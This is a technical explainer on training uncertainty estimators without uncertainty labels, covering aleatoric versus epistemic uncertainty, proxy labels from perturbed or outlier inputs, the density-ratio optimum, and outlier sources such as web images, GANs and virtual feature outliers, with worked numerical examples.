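# Training uncertainty estimators without uncertainty labels, using synthetic out-of-distribution inputs and injected noise

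## Two kinds of uncertainty and why neither has labels

A predictive model is a function with adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns an answer, such as a class name or a number. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match those in a dataset. Uncertainty estimation adds a second output, a number that should be high when the model's answer is likely to be wrong, so that a person or a backup system can take over.

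Most datasets have labels but no information about how uncertain those labels are. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) describes this as one of the field's open problems. One family of methods works around it by collecting unfamiliar inputs, or adding noise to ordinary ones, and training the model to report high uncertainty on them. What a model can learn this way depends on which of two kinds of uncertainty the dataset leaves out.

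### A line with a noisy stretch and a gap

Suppose a model predicts a number y from a number x between 0 and 10. The true relation is a smooth curve f(x), and a measuring instrument adds a random error to every reading. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 over most of the range, but 2 between x = 2 and x = 4, where the instrument works badly. Nobody has taken a reading between x = 6 and x = 8. The training distribution describes how often each value of x occurs among the readings. An input drawn from this distribution is in-distribution, while x = 7 is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it could never have been drawn from it.

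At x = 3, even a model that reproduced f exactly would often miss the next reading by about 2. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove because the input does not determine the answer. At x = 7, which lies in a gap in the data, countless curves pass through the readings on both sides but differ inside the gap, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. More or better data could reduce it, and a handful of readings near x = 7 would remove most of it.

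*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to make the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" standard in deep learning. In the paper's street scenes, the aleatoric estimate rose along the edges of objects and on things far from the camera. In one case where the model missed a footpath, the epistemic estimate rose there but the aleatoric one did not.

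### Splitting the spread of a prediction

Many parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, and the usual formulas exploit this. Write θ for one such setting. A deep ensemble, for example, consists of several copies of one network, each trained from a different random start, so that each copy has its own θ. For an input x, every copy predicts a mean for y and a variance around that mean. The law of total variance, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe as the most common decomposition for regression, then reads:

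Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ])

Here Var(y | x) is the total variance of the prediction at x, while E[y | x, θ] and Var(y | x, θ) are the mean and variance that one copy predicts. E_θ and Var_θ take the average and the variance across copies. The average predicted variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic estimate. Suppose three copies predict means of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 at x = 3, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is below 0.01. At x = 7 they predict means of 2, 5 and 8, each with a variance of 0.25, so the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 6.

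For classification, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log 2, about 0.693, when two classes are equally likely. The counterpart of the variance formula is:

H(y | x, D) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x, D)

D is the training data, H(y | x, D) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and H(y | x, θ) is the entropy of one copy's prediction. I(y; θ | x, D) is the mutual information between answer and parameters, which is how much knowing the right θ would lower the entropy of the answer, on average. If two copies both give 50:50 odds, the total entropy is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. If one copy gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is again 50:50 and the total is again 0.693.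 But each copy's own entropy is only 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is epistemic.

Both formulas use only the model's own outputs. Whether 4 is the right variance at x = 3 depends on the instrument, and an ordinary dataset provides little information about it.

### Why one answer per input labels neither kind

An ordinary dataset has one y for each x. The only evidence of uncertainty at that x is the residual, the difference between the reading and the model's prediction f̂(x). For a reading that the model did not train on, the expected square of the residual is

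E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

where σ²(x) is the variance of the noise and the last term is the model's own squared error. A residual of 2 may come from a bad instrument and a perfect model, or from a perfect instrument and a model that is off by 2. Even when the model is perfect, one residual is a poor gauge of the noise: in the noisy stretch about one residual in five is smaller than 0.5. On the training readings themselves matters are worse, because a flexible network can pass through every point and leave no residuals at all.

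There is a roundabout way to learn the aleatoric part. Kendall and Gal have the network output a variance σ̂²(x) next to its prediction ŷ(x), and minimise

(y − ŷ(x))² / (2σ̂²(x)) + ½ log σ̂²(x)

A larger predicted variance shrinks the residual term in the loss but raises the logarithm term, so over a group of similar inputs the best σ̂² is their average squared residual. The variance can therefore be learned without "uncertainty labels", but errors in the predicted mean also inflate it. Jiménez and colleagues show this on a synthetic curve that oscillates fast and almost without noise for x below 0.4, then runs smoothly with heavy noise above. Their deep ensemble failed to recover the oscillations and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, when it should have reported the reverse. Its members agreed because regularisation, the pressure towards simple functions during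 training, had led them all to the same mistake.

There are no residuals in the gap, so this loss does not constrain the output at x = 7. A dataset also couldn't store the right epistemic value for each input, because that value depends on the model and its training as well as on the input. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using synthetic animal pictures whose true class probabilities could be computed. The aleatoric part of the loss stayed at 0.012 for every classifier. The epistemic part fell from 0.160 with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000 for a ResNet-18, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for a vision transformer on the same data.

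Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under standard assumptions, the mutual-information term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. When they split an estimate of that term by cause, most of it came from the randomness of training, including the random initialization, and less came from which examples happened to be in the dataset.

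### What real labels would take

Repeated measurements at the same input give an aleatoric label. Fifty readings at x = 3 would put the standard deviation near 2 without any model. The image dataset CIFAR-10H comes close to this. About fifty people labelled each of its 10,000 pictures, and the spread of their votes stands in for the true distribution of answers. Such a distribution also lets one compute regret, the term *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses for how much a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Regret is an epistemic label for one model at one input, and the paper stresses that it cannot be calculated from single-label data.

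Labels of this kind are useful. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a study of models that predict human-readable concepts, compared several ways of training the aleatoric output. The correlation used to score this output was 0.785 with annotator disagreement as the training target, 0.523 with a variance-learning loss instead, and 0.356 for a baseline with only a proxy.

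The other source of uncertainty labels is a simulator. Valdenegro-Toro proposed building simulations that produce these labels automatically, and the animal pictures of Khorasani and colleagues are an example. They fitted a generative model with computable densities to each class of real photographs, generated new pictures from these models, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each class. The labels are exact for the synthetic data, but they are useful for real data only to the extent that the two are similar.

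Fifty answers per input is a lot to collect, but even two change what a model can learn. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues proved this for regression in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2025), extending a 2024 result for classification by Johnson and colleagues. Suppose a model cannot tell two equally common inputs a and b apart. The true mean is 0 at a and 4 at b, and the noise variance is 1 at both. The model's best prediction for either input is a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. Noise accounts for 1 of that 5 and the confusion of a with b accounts for 4, but the model cannot learn this split from one answer per input.

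Suppose the model is instead trained on triplets (x, y₁, y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are independent readings at the same x, and learns to predict the pair. The noise in the two readings is independent, so it adds nothing to their covariance. But a model that cannot tell a from b has to predict that a y₁ near 4 goes with a y₂ near 4, and its predicted covariance is exactly 4, the epistemic part of the variance. If the dataset has only one reading per input and the researcher copies it to make the pair, the covariance is 5, the total variance including noise. In practice, the network makes one prediction, then makes a second with the first answer as an extra input. The covariance is calculated from how much the second prediction depends on that answer.

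In a test on the curve x sin x with noise concentrated around 0, training on real pairs gave a covariance that was large only outside the training range. Training on copied readings gave one that peaked at 0, where the noise was. On wind-tunnel measurements of an airfoil, the average size of the covariance rose from 0.0009 on the training data to 0.0117 at an air speed slower than any in training, though the figure varied widely between runs. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, one whose predicted distributions are right on average over the inputs it cannot distinguish. Foglia and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this for OOD inputs. Two answers per input can therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty where data exist, but there is no guarantee that they do so in the gap at x = 7.

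### Scoring an estimate without uncertainty labels

Most evaluations therefore compare uncertainty with whether the model was right, which can be checked against the dataset. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Error detection means ranking a model's mistakes above its correct answers. OOD detection uses the same measure to rank OOD inputs above in-distribution ones.

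Rank correlation with error, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the order of the inputs by uncertainty matches their order by size of error, so it requires more than marking each prediction right or wrong. It runs from −1 to 1. If three inputs rank 1, 2, 3 by uncertainty and 1, 3, 2 by error, the correlation is 0.5.

Other measures use the stated probabilities directly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. With several classes, many papers sum the squared differences over all of them. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. It is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 4.6 for 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In regression,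 a probability density replaces the probability.

Expected calibration error measures how closely stated confidence matches how often predictions are right. One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 60 out of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have a confidence and accuracy of 0.6, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

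None of these scores isolates epistemic uncertainty. A reading at x = 3 will often be far from the prediction for reasons unrelated to the model. OOD detection has a different flaw. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal detector depends only on the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density at x, not on the model's errors. When they ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H by regret and by OOD detection, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the in-distribution ones and 0.04 for very different ones.

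### The dispute over "reducible"

Textbooks call epistemic uncertainty reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but several recent papers criticize this shorthand. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a parabola. One school counts the leftover error as aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while another counts it as epistemic because a richer model would. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call existing discussions incoherent and argue that "reducible" has no meaning until one specifies a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting new data.

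*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the complaint with an example. All training inputs sit at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At X = 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect at X = 0. For a query at X = 1, the mutual-information term stays at log 2 no matter how much training data is added, but a single observation at X = 1 reduces it to zero. The standard measure therefore counts this uncertainty as epistemic, even though it doesn't fit the standard definition, "vanishes with more training data". Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

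Others keep both terms but define them more precisely. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true distribution of y given x, and adds that measuring more features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The 2025 ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also recommends keeping the terms, provided that authors define exactly what they mean.

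The objections are stronger against the word "reducible" than against the distinction itself. Once the features in x are fixed, the spread of y at that x is aleatoric, and any difference between the model's prediction and the true distribution is epistemic, including the straight line's misfit. Young's example then fits under "better data", meaning data from regions the training distribution never reaches. Those regions include the gap on the line and most of the inputs that perturbation-based methods are meant to cover.

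### Proxy labels

Those methods do not rely on measurements of uncertainty. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, a label, an internal feature or the model itself, meant to create a case that should be uncertain. A proxy label is a training target for uncertainty that the researcher assigns based on how the example was produced. On the line, one could draw values of x from the gap and label them "high epistemic uncertainty", or add random errors to readings in a clean stretch and label them "high aleatoric uncertainty". Some methods instead perturb the input and use the model's actual error as the target. Proxy labels take almost no effort to produce, and researchers can create them where the dataset has no readings. But at x = 7, a model whose curve happens to cross the gap correctly receives the same label as a model that is off by 3.

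## What a model learns when perturbed inputs are labelled uncertain

Most methods that train on proxy labels use the same training loop, and the simplest version of that loop has an exact formula for the optimal output.

### The training loop

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary training examples, each an input x with its label y.
2. Make a second batch of inputs, written x̃. These can be copies of the first batch with random noise added, or they can come from an outlier set, which is a collection of real or generated OOD inputs.
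3. Give every x̃ a target that stands for high uncertainty. For a classifier this might be equal probability for every class, and for regression a very wide bell curve.
4. Compute the usual loss on the first batch. On the second batch, compute how far the model's output is from the target, multiply this by a weight, and add it to the usual loss.
5. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the sum, then start again with new batches.

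Written as one objective, this is

L(θ) = E_train[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E_pert[D(t(x̃) ‖ u_θ(x̃))]

The first term is the average task loss ℓ between the model's answer f_θ(x) and the label. In the second term, u_θ(x̃) is the output that expresses uncertainty and t(x̃) is its target. D is a divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical, and λ is the weight.

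*Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) uses this objective to make regression models uncertain on noisy copies of their training inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses it to push a classifier towards equal probabilities on an outlier set, with λ set to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The second term alone would make the model uncertain everywhere, and the first term prevents this. But many noisy copies fall close to ordinary training inputs, so the model is trained on conflicting targets for nearly the same x, and its output ends up between them.

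### The optimum is a density ratio

The compromise is easiest to calculate when the uncertainty output is a single number u(x) between 0 and 1, with a target of 1 on perturbed inputs and 0 on ordinary ones. One of the models that Hafner and colleagues tested has an output of this kind. The usual loss for such an output is cross-entropy, which is −log u(x) for a perturbed input and −log(1 − u(x)) for an ordinary one. Let p_train(x) and p_pert(x) be the densities of ordinary and perturbed inputs. If both kinds have equal weight, the expected loss is

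−∫ [p_train(x) log(1 − u(x)) + p_pert(x) log u(x)] dx

A sufficiently flexible network can choose u(x) separately at every x, so one can minimise the loss point by point. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives p_train(x)/(1 − u) = p_pert(x)/u, and therefore

u*(x) = p_pert(x) / (p_train(x) + p_pert(x))

If 69 of every 100 inputs the network receives near x are perturbed, its best output there, u*, is 0.69. Dividing u* by 1 − u* gives the density ratio, p_pert/p_train. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) calls this conversion the "density ratio trick". The formula for u* includes neither the label y nor the model's answer, so u* does not estimate the model's error.

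Real networks only approximate this optimum. The same paper cites numerical evidence that ratios from classifiers can be severely biased when the two samples differ in size or the two distributions barely overlap. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a related problem with a classifier trained to separate the features of ordinary images from those of synthetic objects pasted into them. Plain cross-entropy made the classifier overconfident where training data were scarce.

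### How the score depends on the noise

Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances of independent quantities add, so the perturbed inputs have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The density ratio is then 0.894 · exp(0.1x²), which gives the middle column below. The last column repeats the calculation for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

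| x | Ideal output, noise 0.5 | Ideal output, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The output at x = 0 is close to one half because perturbed inputs, like training inputs, are most common there. An output of 0.47 at that point does not mean that the model's answer has a 47% chance of being wrong. At x = 5, where there are almost no training inputs, the output is 0.92 with the larger noise and 0.53 with the smaller, and the researcher chooses the noise level. If a system sent every input with an output above 0.6 to a human expert, it would send those more than about 2.3 from the centre with the larger noise, but only those more than about 9.1 away with the smaller.

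Both noise sizes rank the inputs in the same order here, but with less regular data the order can change too. Suppose the readings on the line with the gap between x = 6 and x = 8 are spread evenly from 0 to 6, and evenly but a hundred times more thinly from 8 to 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves as many inputs into the neighbourhood of x = 3 as out of it, and the same is true at x = 9. The original and perturbed inputs therefore have equal densities at each point, so the ideal output is 0.5 at both, although there are a hundred times fewer readings around x = 9.

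A perfectly trained network would report its lowest uncertainty right next to the gap. Just below x = 6, no perturbed inputs arrive from the right, so the perturbed density is only half the training density and the ideal output falls to 0.33. Just above x = 6, the ideal output jumps to 1.

If the researcher instead draws the perturbed inputs evenly from between 0 and 10, the ideal output is 0.38 at x = 3 and 0.98 at x = 9. These values are much more sensible, and only the way of making the perturbed inputs has changed.

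### What the score leaves out

Once the perturbation is fixed, the ideal output depends only on where the inputs lie. For example, a model might fit a straight line through the origin to readings with a noise variance of 1, using inputs from the same normal distribution as in the table. With little prior knowledge about the slope, the epistemic variance of its prediction at x is about x²/n, where n is the number of readings. At x = 3, this variance falls from 0.09 with 100 readings to 0.0009 with 10,000, but the ideal output for noise of 0.5 is 0.69 in both cases.

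The ideal output would also be 0.69 if the true relation were a rapidly oscillating curve that the straight line could not fit at all. It would be the same for a second model that fitted this curve perfectly.

Paplhám and colleagues illustrated the difference with a curve whose true values they know everywhere. One region oscillates fast with little noise, another has few training inputs, and a third has heavy noise. They calculated which fifth of the inputs a system should reject for each of several goals. The density ratio, the best score for OOD detection, rejected inputs where training data were sparse, while the best score for avoiding regret rejected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong.

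The derivation above assumes a target of 1 for every perturbed input. If the target is instead the model's measured error, labels and answers matter.

### Several detectors, the same few quantities

Many methods have no separate "perturbed or not" output, and their losses look quite different from the one above. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the optimum for several of these methods, and the resulting scores combine at most two quantities. One is r(x) = 1 − u*(x), the probability that x comes from the training distribution and not from the outliers. The other is the set of class probabilities that an ideal ordinary classifier would give for x. In the table, m(x) is the largest of these class probabilities and K is the number of classes.

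| Method | Training target on outliers | Ideal confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | "Outlier" | r |
| Energy-based detection | High energy | Rises in a straight line with r |
| Background class | An extra class, K + 1 | r, or r · m if the score is the top probability among the real classes |
| Outlier exposure | Equal probability for every class | r · (m − 1/K) + 1/K |

The "energy" in the second row is a number computed from the classifier's raw outputs before they become probabilities. The discriminator, the energy-based detector and the first version of the background class are equivalent at their optimum under measures such as AUROC, which depend only on the order of the scores.

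Even a model that estimates the training density directly, without any outliers, ranks inputs exactly as an ideal discriminator between training data and uniform noise would, because uniform noise has the same density everywhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as one reason density estimates do poorly on images, because learning to tell photographs from static teaches a model little about telling the training photographs from photographs of other things.

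Outlier exposure is different because its score also depends on m, so it can mix up the two kinds of uncertainty. With ten classes, for example, a familiar but ambiguous picture with r = 0.9 and m = 0.3 gets an ideal top probability of 0.28. An unfamiliar picture that happens to look like one of the classes, with r = 0.3 and m = 0.9, gets 0.34, so the classifier is less confident about the familiar picture.

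Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best answer for a photo of that side is equal probability for every country. If the training outliers were pictures of poker chips, the classifier learns to give the same answer for a chip, even though a binary discriminator could easily tell coins from chips. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, since the photo does not determine the country, but the classifier's output does not distinguish it from uncertainty about an unfamiliar object.

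The experiments mostly agree with the theory. The team trained the methods on small photographs, usually from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a separate large image collection as outliers. They set each detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images and measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. Averaged over five dataset combinations, an ordinary classifier accepted 61% of the OOD images. Outlier exposure, the background class and a discriminator that shared its layers with a classifier each accepted 18% to 20%.

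The results behind those averages vary widely between test sets. When trained on CIFAR-10, the shared discriminator accepted 5% of house-number photos, while the ordinary classifier accepted 48%. But on CIFAR-100 photos, which look much like those in CIFAR-10, the discriminator accepted 78% and the ordinary classifier 60%. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the top class probability reduced its acceptance rate to 59%, so the class probabilities helped where the density ratio against the training outliers separated the two datasets poorly.

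The choice of outliers mattered far more than the choice of loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained one discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise, and another to separate them from copies with 10% of their pixels changed. Both recognised uniform noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but on seven other kinds of images they averaged 0.46 and 0.53 respectively, which is about chance.

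These equivalences all apply to the ideal optimum, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training may approach it very slowly. Architecture also affects the results. On CIFAR-10, a discriminator trained as a separate network accepted 23% of OOD images on average, while one that shared its layers with a classifier accepted 20%. A shared network can therefore benefit from what it learned for the main task, even though the discriminator's own loss does not require this.

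### When a density ratio is a useful stand-in

Sometimes the only goal is to detect unusual inputs. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an input in a region of low probability under normal conditions, without reference to a predictive model. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking inputs by training density is optimal if the outliers are uniformly distributed in the chosen representation, the set of numbers that encodes each input. The choice of representation matters because inputs that are uniformly distributed in one representation are usually not in another.

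There is also a good argument for using density as a guide to epistemic uncertainty. In *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, Park and Blei (2023) propose that a model's uncertainty should always follow the density of its training inputs. They start from Bayesian linear regression, where the epistemic variance at x is already proportional to the negative logarithm of a normal density fitted to the training inputs, apart from an additive constant. For example, in the straight-line model above, the epistemic variance is x²/n, and the logarithm of the density ratio for noise of 0.5 is 0.1x² − 0.11. Both grow with x², so the ratio ranks all inputs correctly by epistemic variance, although it does not give the size of that variance.

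Something similar holds for more flexible models. In 1995, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, derived the approximation

epistemic variance at x ≈ σ² / (N · p_train(x) · V(x))

where σ² is the noise variance, N is the number of training points, and V(x) is roughly the size of the region whose readings influence the prediction at x. The simplest case is a model that divides the input range into bins and predicts the average reading in each. The average of 100 readings with a noise variance of 0.25 has a variance of 0.0025, and the average of four such readings has a variance of 0.0625. For Gaussian processes, a family of models that predict from similarity to the training points, *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) likewise starts from the observation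 that data close to x usually reduce the variance there the most.

Williams and colleagues state that the approximation is valid at best where training data are dense. In those regions, the noise is much larger than the epistemic variance. Where data are sparse, the model uses distant training points, and epistemic variance no longer has a simple relation to density. In their experiments, epistemic variance was still larger where there were fewer training points, so density can remain a rough guide even where the formula fails.

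The formula also shows that density ranks inputs correctly only if the noise and the width V(x) are similar across inputs and the model is flexible enough to follow the true curve. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one bin and 0.5 in another, the epistemic variance differs by a factor of 16 even when both bins contain the same number of readings. A density ratio is therefore most useful for ranking inputs for one model and one dataset, when noise and difficulty vary little across the inputs and the perturbed inputs cover the input space evenly. With the evenly spread perturbations on the line, it would correctly put x = 7 at the top. But it would wrongly rank a thinly sampled stretch where the curve is almost straight above a densely sampled one where the curve oscillates too fast for the model to follow.

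## Where out-of-distribution training inputs come from and how far their effect reaches

In the one-dimensional example with the gap, a researcher could draw perturbed inputs evenly between 0 and 10 and cover every place where the model might be wrong. This is impossible for images, because even a 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and any set of training outliers fills only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The outliers are therefore useful only if training on them also makes the network uncertain on outliers that were not in the training set.

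### Why noise covers so little of an image space

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a photograph. Each value changes only slightly, but the squared changes add up, so the noisy copy lands about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 units from the original. Almost every copy lies between 5.3 and 5.8 units away, so the copies form a thin, hollow shell around the photograph.

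The noise moves each copy in a nearly random direction. A second photograph whose pixel values typically differ from those of the first by 0.35 is about 19 units away. Of the 5.5 units that a copy moves, typically only about 0.1, or half a percent of the distance between the photographs, is towards or away from the second one. Among a million copies, the one that moves farthest towards the second photograph would move only about 0.5 units in that direction. The rest of the noise would push it sideways, leaving it slightly farther from the second photograph than the original was. Stronger noise makes the shell larger, but the directions remain random, so the copies turn into static rather than pictures of other things.

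Uniform noise does not solve the problem either. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues point out in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) that a classifier would need massive amounts of it to fill a space with many dimensions. Even if each of an image's 3,072 pixel values could only be dark or bright, there would be 2^3,072 possible images, a number with 925 digits.

Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of training images as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly found that discriminators trained on noise scored near chance.

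### Collected outlier sets

Outlier exposure uses real images instead. Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers for ten more passes over the data, with equal class probabilities as the target on images scraped from the web. They removed every scraped image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, and tested on kinds of OOD images that were not in the outlier set. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and the share of CIFAR-100 images fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The method also worked for text. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the AUROC of a film-review classifier rose from 0.62 to 0.89.

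These 2018 results suggest that training on one kind of outlier can help a classifier detect very different ones. A house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis as outliers, even though emojis look nothing like natural images.

The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a ranking score that accounts for how rare the OOD inputs are. AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. In the main experiments, cutting the outlier set to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

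Outliers also have to be similar enough to the training data that the network cannot tell them apart by a trivial cue. In the text experiments, preprocessing the outliers to look more like the training text significantly improved detection. But giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers made the detector better at the hardest cases and slightly worse at recognising plain noise.

Liznerski and colleagues found that very few outliers can be enough for a simpler task, in which one class of images is normal and every other class is an anomaly. On 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier beat the previous best method with only about 256 random outliers. They also searched for the best and worst single outliers on ten ImageNet classes. The best gave the classifier an AUROC of 0.755, and the worst gave 0.263, far below chance. The methods needed more outliers when many classes counted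 as normal.

The approach fails when the outliers have little to do with the anomalies. On photographs of manufactured parts, where the anomalies are defects such as a damaged screw, two detectors trained with ImageNet pictures as outliers scored 0.66 and about 0.70, while the best specialised method scored about 0.99. Adding more ImageNet pictures made almost no difference.

A collected set can also be contaminated. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that images scraped from the web often show classes the model is trained to recognize, and that cleaning the set by hand is expensive. A model trained on the raw set may also learn superficial differences between the scraped images and the ordinary training data instead of differences in what the pictures show. Their method uses the model's energy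 score to sort the scraped images into three groups. It adds the clearly familiar images to the ordinary training data, uses the clearly unfamiliar ones as outliers, and leaves out the rest.

Large pre-trained models can make the outlier set unnecessary for some tasks. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can detect anomalies by comparing an image with the phrases "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". Liznerski and colleagues found that this method, without any further training, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.977 for the best network trained from scratch with outliers. On handwritten digits, however, CLIP scored only 0.59. The researchers also caution that pre-training data may contain the kinds of objects later used as test anomalies.

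### Generated samples at the edge of the data

If no suitable collection exists, a second network can generate the outliers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish these from real ones. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training data. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), by Lee and colleagues, adds the goal of generating images for which the classifier's probabilities are as equal as possible across classes. The classifier is trained at the same time to give equal probabilities on these images. The two goals should push the samples to the edge of the data, where they still resemble training images but belong to no class.

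Training on boundary samples relies on the intuition, described in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018), that flat outputs on these samples "will propagate to all out of distribution samples". For this to work, the samples should at least surround the data.

In Lee and colleagues' demonstration with two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN produced points inside the clusters, while their GAN produced points around the edges. But according to *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), the classifier in that demonstration had already been trained on out-of-distribution points close to the clusters, so it had already learned where the edges were. In the 2019 study, training the classifier and generator together on two-dimensional data produced points that covered only part of the boundary, even after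 much tuning. This is probably because the generator's loss rewards any point where the classifier is unsure, so the generator can reach a low loss without covering the whole boundary.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same problem and instead proposes making outliers by moving each training point in directions in which the training data do not vary. Because every training point gets its own outliers, these outliers should surround the data much more evenly.

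Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN samples with real outliers. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.881 for an ordinary classifier, 0.896 for one trained alongside a GAN, and 0.972 after they trained the GAN version further on real outliers. Before this further training, the GAN version had a higher false alarm rate at the 95% threshold (37.3%) than the ordinary classifier (32.3%). This comparison used one setting for all test sets, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned the networks separately for each. Hendrycks and colleagues left out larger images and text because the GANs of the time could not generate them reliably.

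### Outliers made from the network's own features

It is much cheaper to generate only the features of an outlier, the few hundred numbers in the last hidden layer from which the classifier computes its answer. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in three steps. It fits a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws random points from the tails of these distributions, and trains the network to separate these points from real features by their energy. For a feature vector z and raw class outputs f_k(z), the energy is

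E(z) = −log Σ exp(f_k(z))

With three classes, the energy is about −8 when the raw outputs are 8, 0 and 0, and about −1.6 when they are 1, 0 and 0, so higher energy goes with lower confidence.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, criticise the Gaussian assumption because real features often form more complicated shapes. Points from the Gaussian's tails can then overlap with real features or land where no real input would. Their method finds the directions in which a class's features vary least and places outliers along them, starting from the class centre.

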